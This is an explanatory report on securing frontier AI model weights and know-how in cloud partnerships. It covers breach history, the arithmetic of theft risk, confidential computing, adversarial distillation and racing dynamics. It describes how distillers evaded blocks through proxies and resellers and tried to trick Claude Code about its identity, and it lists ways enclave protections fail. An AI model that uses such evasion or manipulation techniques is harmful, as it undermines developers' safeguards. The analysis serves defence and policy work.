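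The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the intrusion, with the help of a log that Microsoft gave only to customers with a premium licence. Microsoft then investigated 46 possible explanations, but when the board finished its review in March 2024, the company still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. Microsoft had published a probable cause in September 2023. It soon realised that it had no evidence for a central part of that account, but did not correct the statement for six months.

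The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. In 2021, after a large outage, Microsoft stopped replacing its signing keys by hand, although it had no automatic system for replacing them. That year it also let an employee of a newly acquired company connect a compromised laptop to its network. In January 2024, during the board's review, Microsoft disclosed that a different group, which the US government attributes to Russian intelligence, had accessed sensitive corporate email. The group also accessed some of Microsoft's source code.

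The board did not report that the stolen key gave access to any AI model. A developer also has to worry that a host may be unable to work out how a thief got in. A developer could catch a theft that its host had missed, as the State Department did, but only if the host supplies detailed logs.

The board did not find the same faults at other large cloud companies. After a 2009 hacking campaign that security companies link to the same group, Google rebuilt its login system so that it records most of the passes it issues and can recognise a forged one. Amazon uses keys that can each authorise much less. These descriptions come largely from the companies' briefings to the board, so they are weaker evidence than the findings on Microsoft. Still, they suggest that which partner a developer chooses matters more than whether the partner is large.

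Microsoft began a reform programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. Lawfare called the programme's first version "lackluster", but some later changes directly address the board's criticisms. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Purges Dormant Azure Tenants, Rotates Keys to Prevent Repeat Nation-State Hack* reports that Microsoft says it has moved all its keys for signing login passes into specialised hardware or confidential virtual machines, and now replaces them automatically. According to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), phishing-resistant logins now cover 99.97% of the company's combinations of users and devices, and the company has removed 1.4 million unused apps. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three of the programme's objectives as complete, three as nearly complete and twelve as showing significant progress.

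Microsoft reported these figures itself, and the high percentages are only partly reassuring because one forgotten key was enough for the 2023 breach. Microsoft is probably a much safer host now than it was then. It is harder to say whether it is safer than OpenAI or Anthropic, because no similar investigation of either developer is public.

### Replacing a holder and adding one

Even if a partner is clearly safer than the developer, giving it the weights may increase the risk of theft. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a developer has a 10% chance of having the weights stolen over some period and a partner has a 4% chance. If the partner replaces the developer as the only holder, the risk falls to 4%.

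If the partner is an additional holder, a thief can succeed at either company. Assuming the two risks are independent, the chance that both keep their copies safe is 0.90 × 0.96, or 86.4%, so the chance that at least one loses the weights is 13.6%. With any number of holders whose independent chances of theft are p1 to pn, the chance that at least one loses the weights is

1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)…(1 − pn).

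Each new holder increases this figure unless its own risk is zero or its arrival makes another holder safer. A partner might make the developer safer by lending it security staff or better tools. To keep the figure from rising, the partnership would have to cut the developer's own risk, x, to 6.25%, the solution to (1 − x) × 0.96 = 0.90. That is a reduction of more than a third.

With three partners at 4% each, the total would be 20.4%. The three partners alone would account for 11.5%, so the developer could not bring the total back to 10% however well it protected its own copy.

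#### Why developers keep a copy

A developer that still trains models rarely gives up its own copy of the weights. Training changes the weights constantly, and researchers need access to the finished model to fine-tune it, study its internal workings and test it for dangerous abilities. A developer would also be reluctant to depend on a partner, possibly a competitor, for access to its most valuable asset.

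A developer could instead keep all its weights in the partner's better-guarded buildings and have its own staff work on them remotely. A thief could no longer take the weights from the developer's offices, but could still bribe one of its researchers or steal a password. If the risk of theft through the developer's staff were 3% and the risk at the partner's site were 4%, the total would be about 6.9%, down from the original 10%. This is the most realistic way for a partnership to reduce theft, but it works only if the developer deletes its other copies.

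#### Shared weaknesses

The formula assumes that thefts from the two companies are independent. In practice, companies use many of the same chips, suppliers and software, so the same flaw may expose both. Suppose a flaw in shared equipment creates a 3% chance of theft from both companies at once, and their other risks are independent. If their individual totals stay at 10% and 4%, the chance that at least one loses the weights is about 10.9%, rather than the 13.6% the formula gives, because the developer already faced much of the partner's risk. A developer that begins selling through a cloud company whose machines already store its weights is in roughly this position.

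A weakness that the partnership itself creates raises the risk of theft. If a new connection between the companies gives hackers another way into the developer's network and raises the developer's own risk from 10% to 12%, the total risk rises to 15.5%.

The result also depends on the attacker. Amateurs would probably fail against both companies, so the partner's copy adds little risk from them. If a state's top-priority operation had a 95% chance of success against the developer and 60% against the partner, adding the partner would raise the overall chance of theft only to 98%. The partner's copy adds the most risk from attackers in between, such as a capable criminal group that would usually fail against either company but might succeed if it can try both.

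### Running a model without being able to read it

Confidential computing could lower the partner's share of the risk because it shuts out both the host's administrators and any hacker who has taken over its machines. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI developer Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, describes the following process.

1. **Encryption.** The developer encrypts the weights and leaves the decryption key with a key service, a system that releases or uses keys only under set rules. The host can keep the encrypted file in ordinary storage.
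2. **A protected area.** The host starts a small program inside an enclave, a section of the hardware whose memory even the machine's operating system cannot read. (It is much smaller than the "weight enclaves" of the SL5 draft, which are groups of machines in a secure building.) The program contains no secrets, so both companies can inspect its source code. They can also each compile it and compare the results, to make sure that nobody has added a function that leaks the weights.
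3. **Attestation.** The hardware computes a digital fingerprint of the program and of the software that started the machine, and signs it. The signed document also contains a new public key from the enclave. Anyone can use that public key to encrypt a message, but only the enclave can decrypt it.
4. **Key release.** The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the approved one. If they match, it encrypts the decryption key with the enclave's public key and sends it over. The host's software passes the message along but cannot open it.
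5. **Decryption.** The enclave recovers the key, decrypts the weights inside the protected hardware and runs the model.

The protection also has to cover the AI chip, which is separate from the main processor and does most of the arithmetic. Some chips, such as Nvidia's H100, can create their own protected area. Others rely on the main processor to keep intruders out, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is not completely secure.

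#### Who controls the key service

The arrangement fails if the cloud host controls the key service. The host's own service is the most convenient option, but the host could bypass the rules and decrypt the weights. A hacker who got into the developer's account there might be able to do the same with only a small change to the rules. Running the service on the developer's own machines avoids this problem, but the developer then has to build and protect a difficult piece of software and connect it to the host over an outside network. For models that need SL4 or SL5, RAND recommends keeping the keys inside the protected hardware.

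A developer that runs its own key service could also refuse to approve new copies. If it cut the partner off, copies already running might continue for a while, but the partner probably could not restart them.

#### Known limits

Pattern Labs and Anthropic list many ways confidential computing can fail. The hardware may have flaws, and someone with physical access to a machine may be able to defeat its protections. A mistake in the enclave program can expose the weights, and so can an old version that still has permission to receive the key. An intruder who reaches the computers where engineers build the program could add malicious code before anyone approves it.

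Physical attacks are a particular concern when the host is the suspected thief, as in the dispute over Claude. Thiergart and colleagues note that makers of commercial AI chips don't promise to resist physical attacks, and found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the main processor for some of their protection. Amazon and Google also design some of the hardware they use, so a developer may have to trust the host to vouch honestly for its own machines. Confidential computing therefore protects better against a hacker or a dishonest administrator than against a host whose executives have ordered a theft.

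It also protects only the copies that use it. Developers usually train models outside an enclave, and a thief could bypass the other precautions by stealing an unencrypted backup. In the earlier example, perfectly protecting the partner's copy would cut the total risk from 13.6% to 10%, the developer's risk before it had a partner. To reduce the risk further, the developer has to protect its own copy as well. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest training the most dangerous models inside protected hardware, so that even their owner could not read the weights directly.

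#### How far companies use it

In mid-2024, RAND's specialists strongly favoured confidential computing but did not consider it ready for production. A year later, a paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic reported that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sold versions that provided some of the necessary guarantees. When announcing the paper, Anthropic said it was still "researching and building" such technology, partly to secure its weights. Cohere, a smaller AI developer, sells a service that uses confidential computing to hide customers' data from the machines' operator. But Cohere's *Security Model* describes this as protection for prompts and responses, which a company can provide without hiding the weights from the host.

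*Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on LessWrong, gave about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch confidential services of this kind by mid-2027. The same protection would lower the risk of theft if the companies also used it for their weights. There is currently little public evidence that any large partner runs a frontier model whose weights it cannot read.

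In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, a proposed standard for exchanging keys. It lets a developer specify which hardware and software may decrypt a model, and withdraw permission later. The standard is meant partly for customers who insist on running a model on their own infrastructure (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). If it works, an employee who copied the file, as one did with Mistral's model, would get only encrypted data.

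OPAQUE says it has tested the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on confidential servers with AMD and Intel processors. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence, because it runs the developer's and host's sides as one ordinary program, with a dummy key and synthetic evidence in place of a real chip's attestation. The standard comes with 91 tests, which check the logic of the exchange but do not cover the verification of AI chips. Pogorelec points out that the standard also cannot detect an attacker who has extracted a signing key from genuine hardware, because the forged attestation would carry a valid signature.

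## How technical know-how spreads through partnerships

Encryption can keep a host from reading a model's weights, but the host's engineers can still learn how the developer builds and runs its models. They learn much of this in meetings, from shared code and by solving problems with the developer's staff.

Unlike a set of weights, a better training method can improve every model a company trains after learning it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to RAND's report on weights, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people say which of a model's answers they prefer and further training makes the model more likely to answer that way. A thief who learned RLHF before it was published would not have gained a working model, but could have made every language model they trained afterwards more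 useful and better behaved.

The RAND researchers also cite an estimate that, as methods improved between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance fell by half about every eight months. If that rate still holds, a company whose methods are L months out of date needs 2^(L/8) times as much computing as the leader to train an equally good model. That is about 1.4 times for a lag of four months, 2.8 times for a year and 8 times for two years.

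The formula probably overstates what a partner gains from a developer's secrets, because much of this progress came from research that anyone could read. More computing power can also make up for worse methods. The computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, so a company whose methods are a year behind could match the leader's model by using as much as the leader would use about eight months later.

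### Training, post-training and inference methods

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues divide know-how into three categories by when developers use it. Training methods include a model's architecture (the pattern of calculations that uses the weights), ways to clean and select data, and rules for choosing a model's size. Post-training methods, such as RLHF, improve a model after it has learned from its main body of data. Inference methods make a finished model cheaper to run or improve its output, for example by storing each weight with fewer digits or by having the model reason step by step. All three categories include working code as well as ideas, but exclude weights, raw data and general knowledge that is already public.

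A host needs some inference methods to serve a model efficiently, and a partner licensed to modify the model also needs some post-training methods. Neither needs to know how the developer selected its data or originally trained the model. In principle, then, a developer can share a model widely without sharing its training methods, which have historically brought large and lasting gains.

### Why know-how is hard to contain

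A valuable idea may take only two sentences to explain, so it can leak more easily than a frontier model's weights, which may fill a terabyte. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list four properties that affect how easily know-how leaks: how large and complex it is, how many people need it for their work, where it is kept, and whether outsiders can work it out from the finished product. A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is hard to steal, but the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The researchers found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to protect.

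One list of 44 ways to get know-how without permission uses the same nine classes as RAND's earlier list for weights. Six of the methods are new, including looking over someone's shoulder at a screen, drawing information out of staff in conversation, and getting it from former employees.

Twenty specialists in AI research and security advised on the list, ten at a workshop in May 2025 and the rest in their own time. They judged which attackers could use each method and which defences would help. They were most worried about methods that work through people, including careless talk by employees. They also thought that even an amateur with a $1,000 budget could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems or a former employee. These are a small panel's opinions about what is feasible, so they don't show how often leaks have happened.

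The list of 44 methods covers only acquisition without permission, so it leaves out anything a contract allows a partner to see. But a partnership creates more opportunities to use many of these methods, because it adds people who may later change jobs, screens that someone could photograph, and suppliers that hold documents.

The main defence in the RAND report is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up secrets so that few people know any one in full and few machines hold it. At the two lowest of the report's five security levels, this is ordinary good practice. The third adds formal classification of information and a programme for spotting dishonest insiders. The top two may require isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security at these top levels to interfere with work more than the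 equivalent protection for weights does, because know-how is in so many places.

Joint engineering makes compartmentalisation harder, because two companies' engineers can't fix a slow model together without showing each other something about how it works. A developer can limit what it shows, perhaps by giving a chip team the calculations that run slowly without explaining how it chose the training data. AI coding assistants can undermine these limits. An assistant that can search a whole codebase may show engineers material they don't have permission to see, and on a joint project those engineers may work for the other company.

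### What partners learn

The best public evidence is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report by staff of the US Federal Trade Commission. It covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, and draws on confidential information that the agency began demanding from companies in January 2024. Staff found that the partnerships give the cloud companies sensitive information that others may be unable to get, which can include models, AI development methods, confidential plans for designing chips together, and figures on customers' usage and revenue. The report combines findings across the partnerships, so it is unclear which company received what.

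Companies can share know-how through chip planning without sharing a training recipe. To design a chip for a developer's future models, a partner needs to know roughly how much memory those models will use and how much data will move between chips. One cloud company described the information it received as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". Its own model builders could use such information to guess the size of the developer's next models, though they would learn little about the training data.

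Partners learn more from code. Amazon copies each Bedrock supplier's inference and training software into an account that Amazon controls, and Microsoft's October 2025 licence covered OpenAI's inference and fine-tuning code. A partner's engineers who can read inference code can see how the developer spreads a model across many chips and which shortcuts make it fast. Fine-tuning code may show how the developer teaches a model something new without damaging its other abilities, but it doesn't necessarily include the much larger system that produced the model.

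Weights also reveal some of the methods behind them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note. Running a model requires knowing how its weights are arranged, so someone with a readable copy can count the layers and measure their width. They can also see whether the model uses a "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model processes each word fragment. But the weights contain no list of the training data and no record of failed experiments, which may have cost the developer more than the one that worked. A host that cannot decrypt the weights cannot learn these details from them.

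Access to a developer's research fills many of those gaps, because a partner can learn why the developer chose a design and what it had already tried. Microsoft had such access under the October terms, though it is unclear whether it still does. At least one cloud company entered a partnership partly to learn. In an internal document quoted by FTC staff, the company worried about waiting for its own models to mature and hoped that a partnership would teach it "the 'art' of refining and reinforcing these types of models". This is good evidence of the company's motives, but it doesn't establish how much the company learned.

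Some know-how is only in people's heads. A researcher who has spent years on large training runs may recognise trouble from signs that nobody has written down. Microsoft acquired this kind of knowledge when it hired most of Inflection's staff. FTC staff mention the potential for partners to exchange talent, but that doesn't show that many people have moved. Researchers also change jobs between companies that have no partnership, though working together probably makes recruitment easier because each company learns which of the other's staff are good.

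How far know-how spreads depends largely on whether a partner's teams share it with each other. Google's cloud engineers might know a lot about how Claude runs while the team that builds Gemini knows nothing about it. FTC staff left open how the cloud companies share information among their cloud, investment and AI development teams. A contract can forbid such sharing, and a partner can keep the teams apart, but the developer would find it hard to prove a breach, because if one of its methods turned up in the partner's next model, the partner might have worked it out independently.

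### Who can use know-how

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with enough chips, data and engineers to carry it out. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all three. They rent chips to frontier developers, and each builds its own AI models. Anthropic's notes on how it trained Claude would hardly help a criminal gang, so giving them to a large partner would change who can build frontier models more than a leak to a small group would.

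Weights are most dangerous in the hands of people who intend harm, because almost anyone can run a finished model. Training methods are most useful to large companies, which governments can regulate and which have reputations to lose. If sharing these methods makes a catastrophe more likely, it is probably by creating another frontier developer rather than by arming terrorists.

Leaks to weaker actors can still matter. Post-training and inference methods can be cheap enough for a small team to use on a publicly downloadable model, and some might help people without specialist training develop dangerous capabilities. A weak actor can also sell the leaked know-how to a stronger one.

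A state with capable AI companies can already put stolen training methods to use, and sharing those methods with a partner gives the state's spies a second place to look for them. For example, the suspected Russian spies who broke into Microsoft's email also reached some of its source code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek to show how far good methods can make up for a shortage of chips. Its models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks despite using about a tenth of the computing power. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also cite analysts who put DeepSeek's hardware spending at well over $500 million, so it was not a weak actor.

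### Independent discovery, published research and safety methods

A partner might have found a developer's method on its own a few months later. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call how long a method remains an advantage its shelf life, and think it ranges from weeks to years. By the formula above, a partner that learns the latest methods four months early needs about 29% less computing power for the models it trains in those months. That would save a lot of money on a large training run but would not turn a company with no frontier model into a leader.

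A single disclosure loses its value as others catch up. Ongoing access to the developer's research gives the partner a new head start with each finding, so how long the access lasts probably matters more than what the partner sees on any one day.

Researchers soon published much of the most important know-how. Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built GPT on it. Researchers also published RLHF that year, and DeepSeek later described its own methods in technical reports. These examples weaken the claim that methods spread mainly through partnerships. They are weaker evidence about the methods that developers still keep secret, which are presumably the ones they think rivals would be slowest to find.

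Methods for making models safer also pass between partners. A licensee that can fine-tune a model, but doesn't know how the developer preserved its refusals of harmful requests, may release a more dangerous version by accident. Sharing the developer's safety methods would make that less likely. Some of these methods also make a model more capable. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model both easier to control and more useful, so a developer that shares its RLHF methods passes on both effects.

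Developers can spread most safety and security methods without partnerships by publishing them. Anthropic and Pattern Labs published their design for confidential computing. The Frontier Model Forum, through which leading developers cooperate on safety, published *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), which explains how companies copy each other's models. Partnerships help most with methods that are too sensitive to publish, such as the details of a filter that blocks questions about weapons. A partner that serves the model to customers may need those details, but publishing them would help people get around the filter.

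Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on whether the wide spread of general improvements is good or bad, and call the question highly contested.

### Distillation without a licence

A company can copy some of a model's abilities through an ordinary customer account by training its own model on the answers it gets, which is called distillation. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes authorised distillation, a cheap and legitimate way to make models, from adversarial distillation, which developers say they have caught Chinese companies doing on a large scale. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the US Senate in April that Anthropic had traced over 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The three companies had used more than 24,000 accounts, or about 670 exchanges per account on average, which a busy honest customer might also reach.

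In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list of accused companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies say the six companies have extracted billions of word fragments from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the core of how they develop models. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

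The agencies describe how the companies hid their activity. Teams of developers shared premium subscriptions and sent requests through cloud companies, resellers that strip out customer details, and unofficial proxies known as "transfer stations". If a model's developer blocked one route, their software switched to another. Some requests were designed to extract the step-by-step reasoning behind an answer, which is useful training data. MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to write its own software, and tried to trick it into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

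The advisory is better evidence that large-scale distillation happened than of how much it helped. The agencies claim that it made development much faster and cheaper, but give no figures. A White House memo in April had made a similar but more cautious claim, that the resulting models "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

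Some of the advisory's dates are also impossible. The agencies say DeepSeek had distilled GPT-5, among other models, by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the accusations as an attack on China's AI development, and that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

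Distillation teaches a model to imitate another model's answers. The company doing it does not learn how the original developer selected its data or kept a training run stable, and has to start again when the developer releases a better model. It also needs a fairly good model of its own to train. A partner with readable weights could distil more efficiently, because it could see the probability that the model gives to every possible next word fragment, and reasoning that customers never see. If the agencies are even roughly right, though, a developer can't keep its models' abilities from spreading by refusing all licences, so a licence mainly adds access to the methods.

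Selling a model through partners can also make distillation harder to detect. When a customer uses Claude on Amazon's cloud, Anthropic apparently receives none of the conversation, so Amazon would have to spot a suspicious pattern. A campaign divided between Anthropic's own service and two clouds might look harmless on each. The NSA, CISA and FBI want developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare their records, but sharing customers' conversations would break the promise of privacy that attracts some customers to the clouds. The agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers, but The Next Web points out that innocent customers would then sometimes get worse answers without knowing it.

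### How much a licence speeds up a partner

None of this evidence measures how much a licence has sped up a partner's own models. The RAND researchers did not try to estimate the effect of losing any particular method, and the agencies studied companies that had no licence. FTC staff said only that the information partners receive "could potentially" help them develop their own models. They also said their study was too narrow for a full economic analysis.

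Measuring what a partner learns from a licence would require comparing its models with the ones it would have built without the licence. Microsoft is the natural case to study because it has had extensive rights to OpenAI's technology and is now building models that it hopes will reach the frontier. But it also has its own chips, Inflection's former staff and everything that other companies have published, and outsiders can't separate the effects. Microsoft relied on OpenAI for a long time, which suggests that a licence does not quickly turn a rich company into a frontier developer. That evidence is weak, partly because Microsoft may not have been free to compete fully before October 2025. Google didn't need Anthropic's methods to reach the frontier with Gemini, though they might still save it time.

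The companies could find out more from their own records, which should show when a partner's engineers first saw a method and when the partner first used it in one of its own models.

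## How the number of actors affects racing and reckless release

A partner that learns enough from a developer to train its own frontier models becomes another competitor. That could make a catastrophe more likely through racing, in which companies cut safety work or release models early because they fear a rival will beat them. A partner that never trains a frontier model can also add to the risk, because it may be able to release or alter the model it holds.

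The main arguments that more actors bring more danger rest on simple models with strong assumptions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote or co-wrote three of the papers behind these arguments, so those three papers are not independent opinions.

### A race between cautious and reckless teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety level, finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

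Suppose one team has a capability of 0.7 and chooses a safety level of 0.8, while a weaker team has a capability of 0.5 and chooses 0.5. Their scores are −0.1 and 0, so the weaker team wins and the chance of disaster is 50%. If µ is large, the gap in capability between two teams is usually too wide for the weaker one to close by choosing less safety.

How much risk teams will take also depends on how much they mind losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, e. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The researchers then calculated the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

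In the simplest case, teams know nobody's capability, including their own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/µ. The cost is the extra danger if it wins, which is ε/n. The team stops cutting safety when the gain and the cost are equal:

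s = µ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

If µ is at least en, the product of enmity (e) and the number of teams (n), every team chooses complete safety. Below that threshold, adding a team raises the risk. Each team becomes less likely to win, so it has less reason to take precautions, while the reward for getting ahead stays the same. Because the threshold is a product, halving enmity offsets doubling the number of teams.

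The results change when teams know more. A team that knows only its own capability takes more precautions the stronger it is. If all teams' capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on how far ahead it is of the second team. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to two and five teams with an enmity of 0.5.

| What teams know | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 5 | Five teams, µ = 5 |
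|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 55.6% | 72.2% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 41.7% | 67.2% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

More teams usually mean more risk, but they reduce risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. This is because only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team rarely wins a race among five teams.

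Frontier developers are probably closest to the last row, because they publish test results and customers compare their models. A partnership may move them closer still, for example through joint chip planning. In the table, learning the rival's capability more than triples the risk for two teams when µ is 5, but lowers it when µ is 1.

A licence might add a team to this race, but Armstrong and colleagues also name sharing technology as a way to build trust and reduce enmity. Nobody can measure µ or e for real companies, so the percentages are illustrations rather than predictions. The model also ends when the first team wins, so it doesn't cover a company that receives a copy of the winning system and later releases it carelessly.

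Another simplification is that every team competes equally with every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption in computer simulations of a related race. Each player either always or never takes precautions, and successful strategies spread. In one case, unsafe players move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and the prize is close. When the chance of disaster from unsafe development is between about 33% and 78%, unsafe development tends to spread even though everyone would be better off with safe development.

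Giving every player the same small number of rivals hardly changed this, but unsafe development became much less common when a few players had many connections and most had few. So who competes with whom can matter, as well as how many compete. However, Cimpeanu and colleagues simulated populations of 100 to about 1,000 players, so their results are weak evidence of how large the effect would be among a handful of frontier developers.

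### What people did in a laboratory race

Direct evidence on how people behave in such races is scarce. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), people acted as companies for small sums of money. The researchers recruited 471 participants online and analysed data from 338 of them. Each participant raced against one other person.

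In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more immediately. Against a Safe opponent, Unsafe paid 2.4 units and Safe paid 1, while against an Unsafe opponent, Unsafe paid 2 and Safe paid 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

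A winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time in the 10% group, 55.8% in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how the other groups behaved, and it had a much larger share of South African participants than the 60% group, so the comparison with it is weaker evidence than a planned one would be.

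The main findings come from exploratory analyses, which researchers choose after seeing the data and which are more likely to turn up chance patterns. The best-supported finding is that players copied their opponents' recklessness. Among players who had chosen Safe in the previous round, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high when the opponent had chosen Unsafe in that round.

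The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. The p-value, the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if none existed, was 0.048 in one full version of the analysis and 0.113 in the other. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

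The rules also meant that choosing Unsafe only occasionally carried little risk. In a nine-round race, one Unsafe choice against an opponent who never made one would win the whole prize, with only a 10% chance of a setback even in the 90% group. The high rates of Unsafe play therefore don't show that people readily accept a 90% chance of losing everything.

A company could be less careful than these players, because a setback in the game hurt only the person who caused it, whereas an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people outside the company. But regulators, customers, concern for its reputation and employees who may object to a reckless release could make it more careful. Fernández Domingos and Han always used two players, so their experiment provides no evidence about whether a third or fourth would increase recklessness.

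Matching an opponent is the behavior most likely to apply to companies, partly because people also do this in other repeated games. If companies do the same, one careless newcomer could do more damage than several careful ones, because other companies may lower their standards in response.

### Errors by well-meaning actors

A reckless release can happen without a race. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers people who all want the best for everyone but judge an action separately. If any one of them can carry it out, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. One landowner, Thomas Austin, did so in 1859, thinking a few would do little harm. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

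Suppose that releasing a certain model would be harmful, and that each of n actors independently has a chance p of wrongly thinking it beneficial. The chance that at least one releases it is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 5%, the chance is 22.6% for five actors and 33.7% for eight. The formula has the same form as the one for theft from several holders, but here there is no theft or intent to harm. Commercial pressure would increase p, because a company that stands to earn billions from a release is likely to find reasons to think it safe.

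The 5% figure is only an example. In the paper's model, p, each actor's chance of missing the harm, depends on how large the harm is compared with the typical error (one standard deviation) in actors' estimates. If the harm equals one typical error, p is 16%, and with four actors the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%. If the harm is three times the typical error, that chance is only 0.7% even with five actors.

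The curse is therefore worst for actions whose harm is hard to predict, which could include a catastrophic release. Experts may disagree about whether a model has a one in a thousand or a one in ten chance of causing a disaster, so their errors could be very large.

The formula also assumes that the actors make mistakes independently. Suppose each still has a 5% chance of error, but 3 percentage points of that come from a misleading safety test that they all rely on. The chance that at least one of five actors errs then falls from 22.6% to about 12.6%. A licensee that always follows the developer's judgement adds nothing to the developer's own 5% chance of error.

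Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the unilateralist's curse. Actors can share their evidence, hold a vote, or let one of them decide for all. They can also act only if they estimate that the benefit is well above zero, because an actor about to act alone should suspect that everyone else saw a problem. With four actors, under the paper's assumptions, each should act only if its estimate exceeds the typical estimation error. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, a LessWrong post, argues that the curse does not affect every group of agents.

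One remedy is a contract that lets only the developer approve a release, so that a single actor decides. It works only if the partner obeys it or has no practical way to release the model itself. It also does not protect against the developer's own mistakes.

The same arithmetic applies when any member of a group can block something useful. If several companies have copies of a dangerous model and all of them must withdraw it, a single company that wrongly thinks the model is safe can keep it in use.

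Others doubt that acting alone is usually harmful. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, cites a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied their contemporaries. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably disapproved. But they add that people may remember the successes better than the failures. The historical objection is weaker for frontier AI if a failure could be irreversible, since later successes would not make up for it.

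### More projects and smaller leads

Some people who favour fewer AI projects argue that each project might produce a system its developers cannot control, even without rivalry or bad judgement. If one such system could cause a catastrophe that well-behaved systems could not prevent, every new project adds to the risk. With an independent 5% chance for each project, five projects again give a 22.6% chance of at least one catastrophe.

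The usual reply is that more projects also mean more chances to solve the safety problem. One careful developer might find a way to make powerful AI reliably safe and share it, or produce convincing evidence that current methods are dangerous. If five developers each had an independent 20% chance of finding a solution, there would be a 67% chance that at least one succeeded. A solution helps much less if its developer keeps it secret, or if another company has already released something dangerous.

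The number of companies is also a crude measure of the chances for a reckless release, because one company may train several very different systems in a year. Closing a developer would reduce the danger less if the others bought its chips and trained more models. A single project could at least examine each system thoroughly before starting on the next.

Sharing can also make a race closer without adding anyone to it. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom argued that if developers freely published their code and research, companies would differ mainly in their computing power and data, and more of them would be near the lead.

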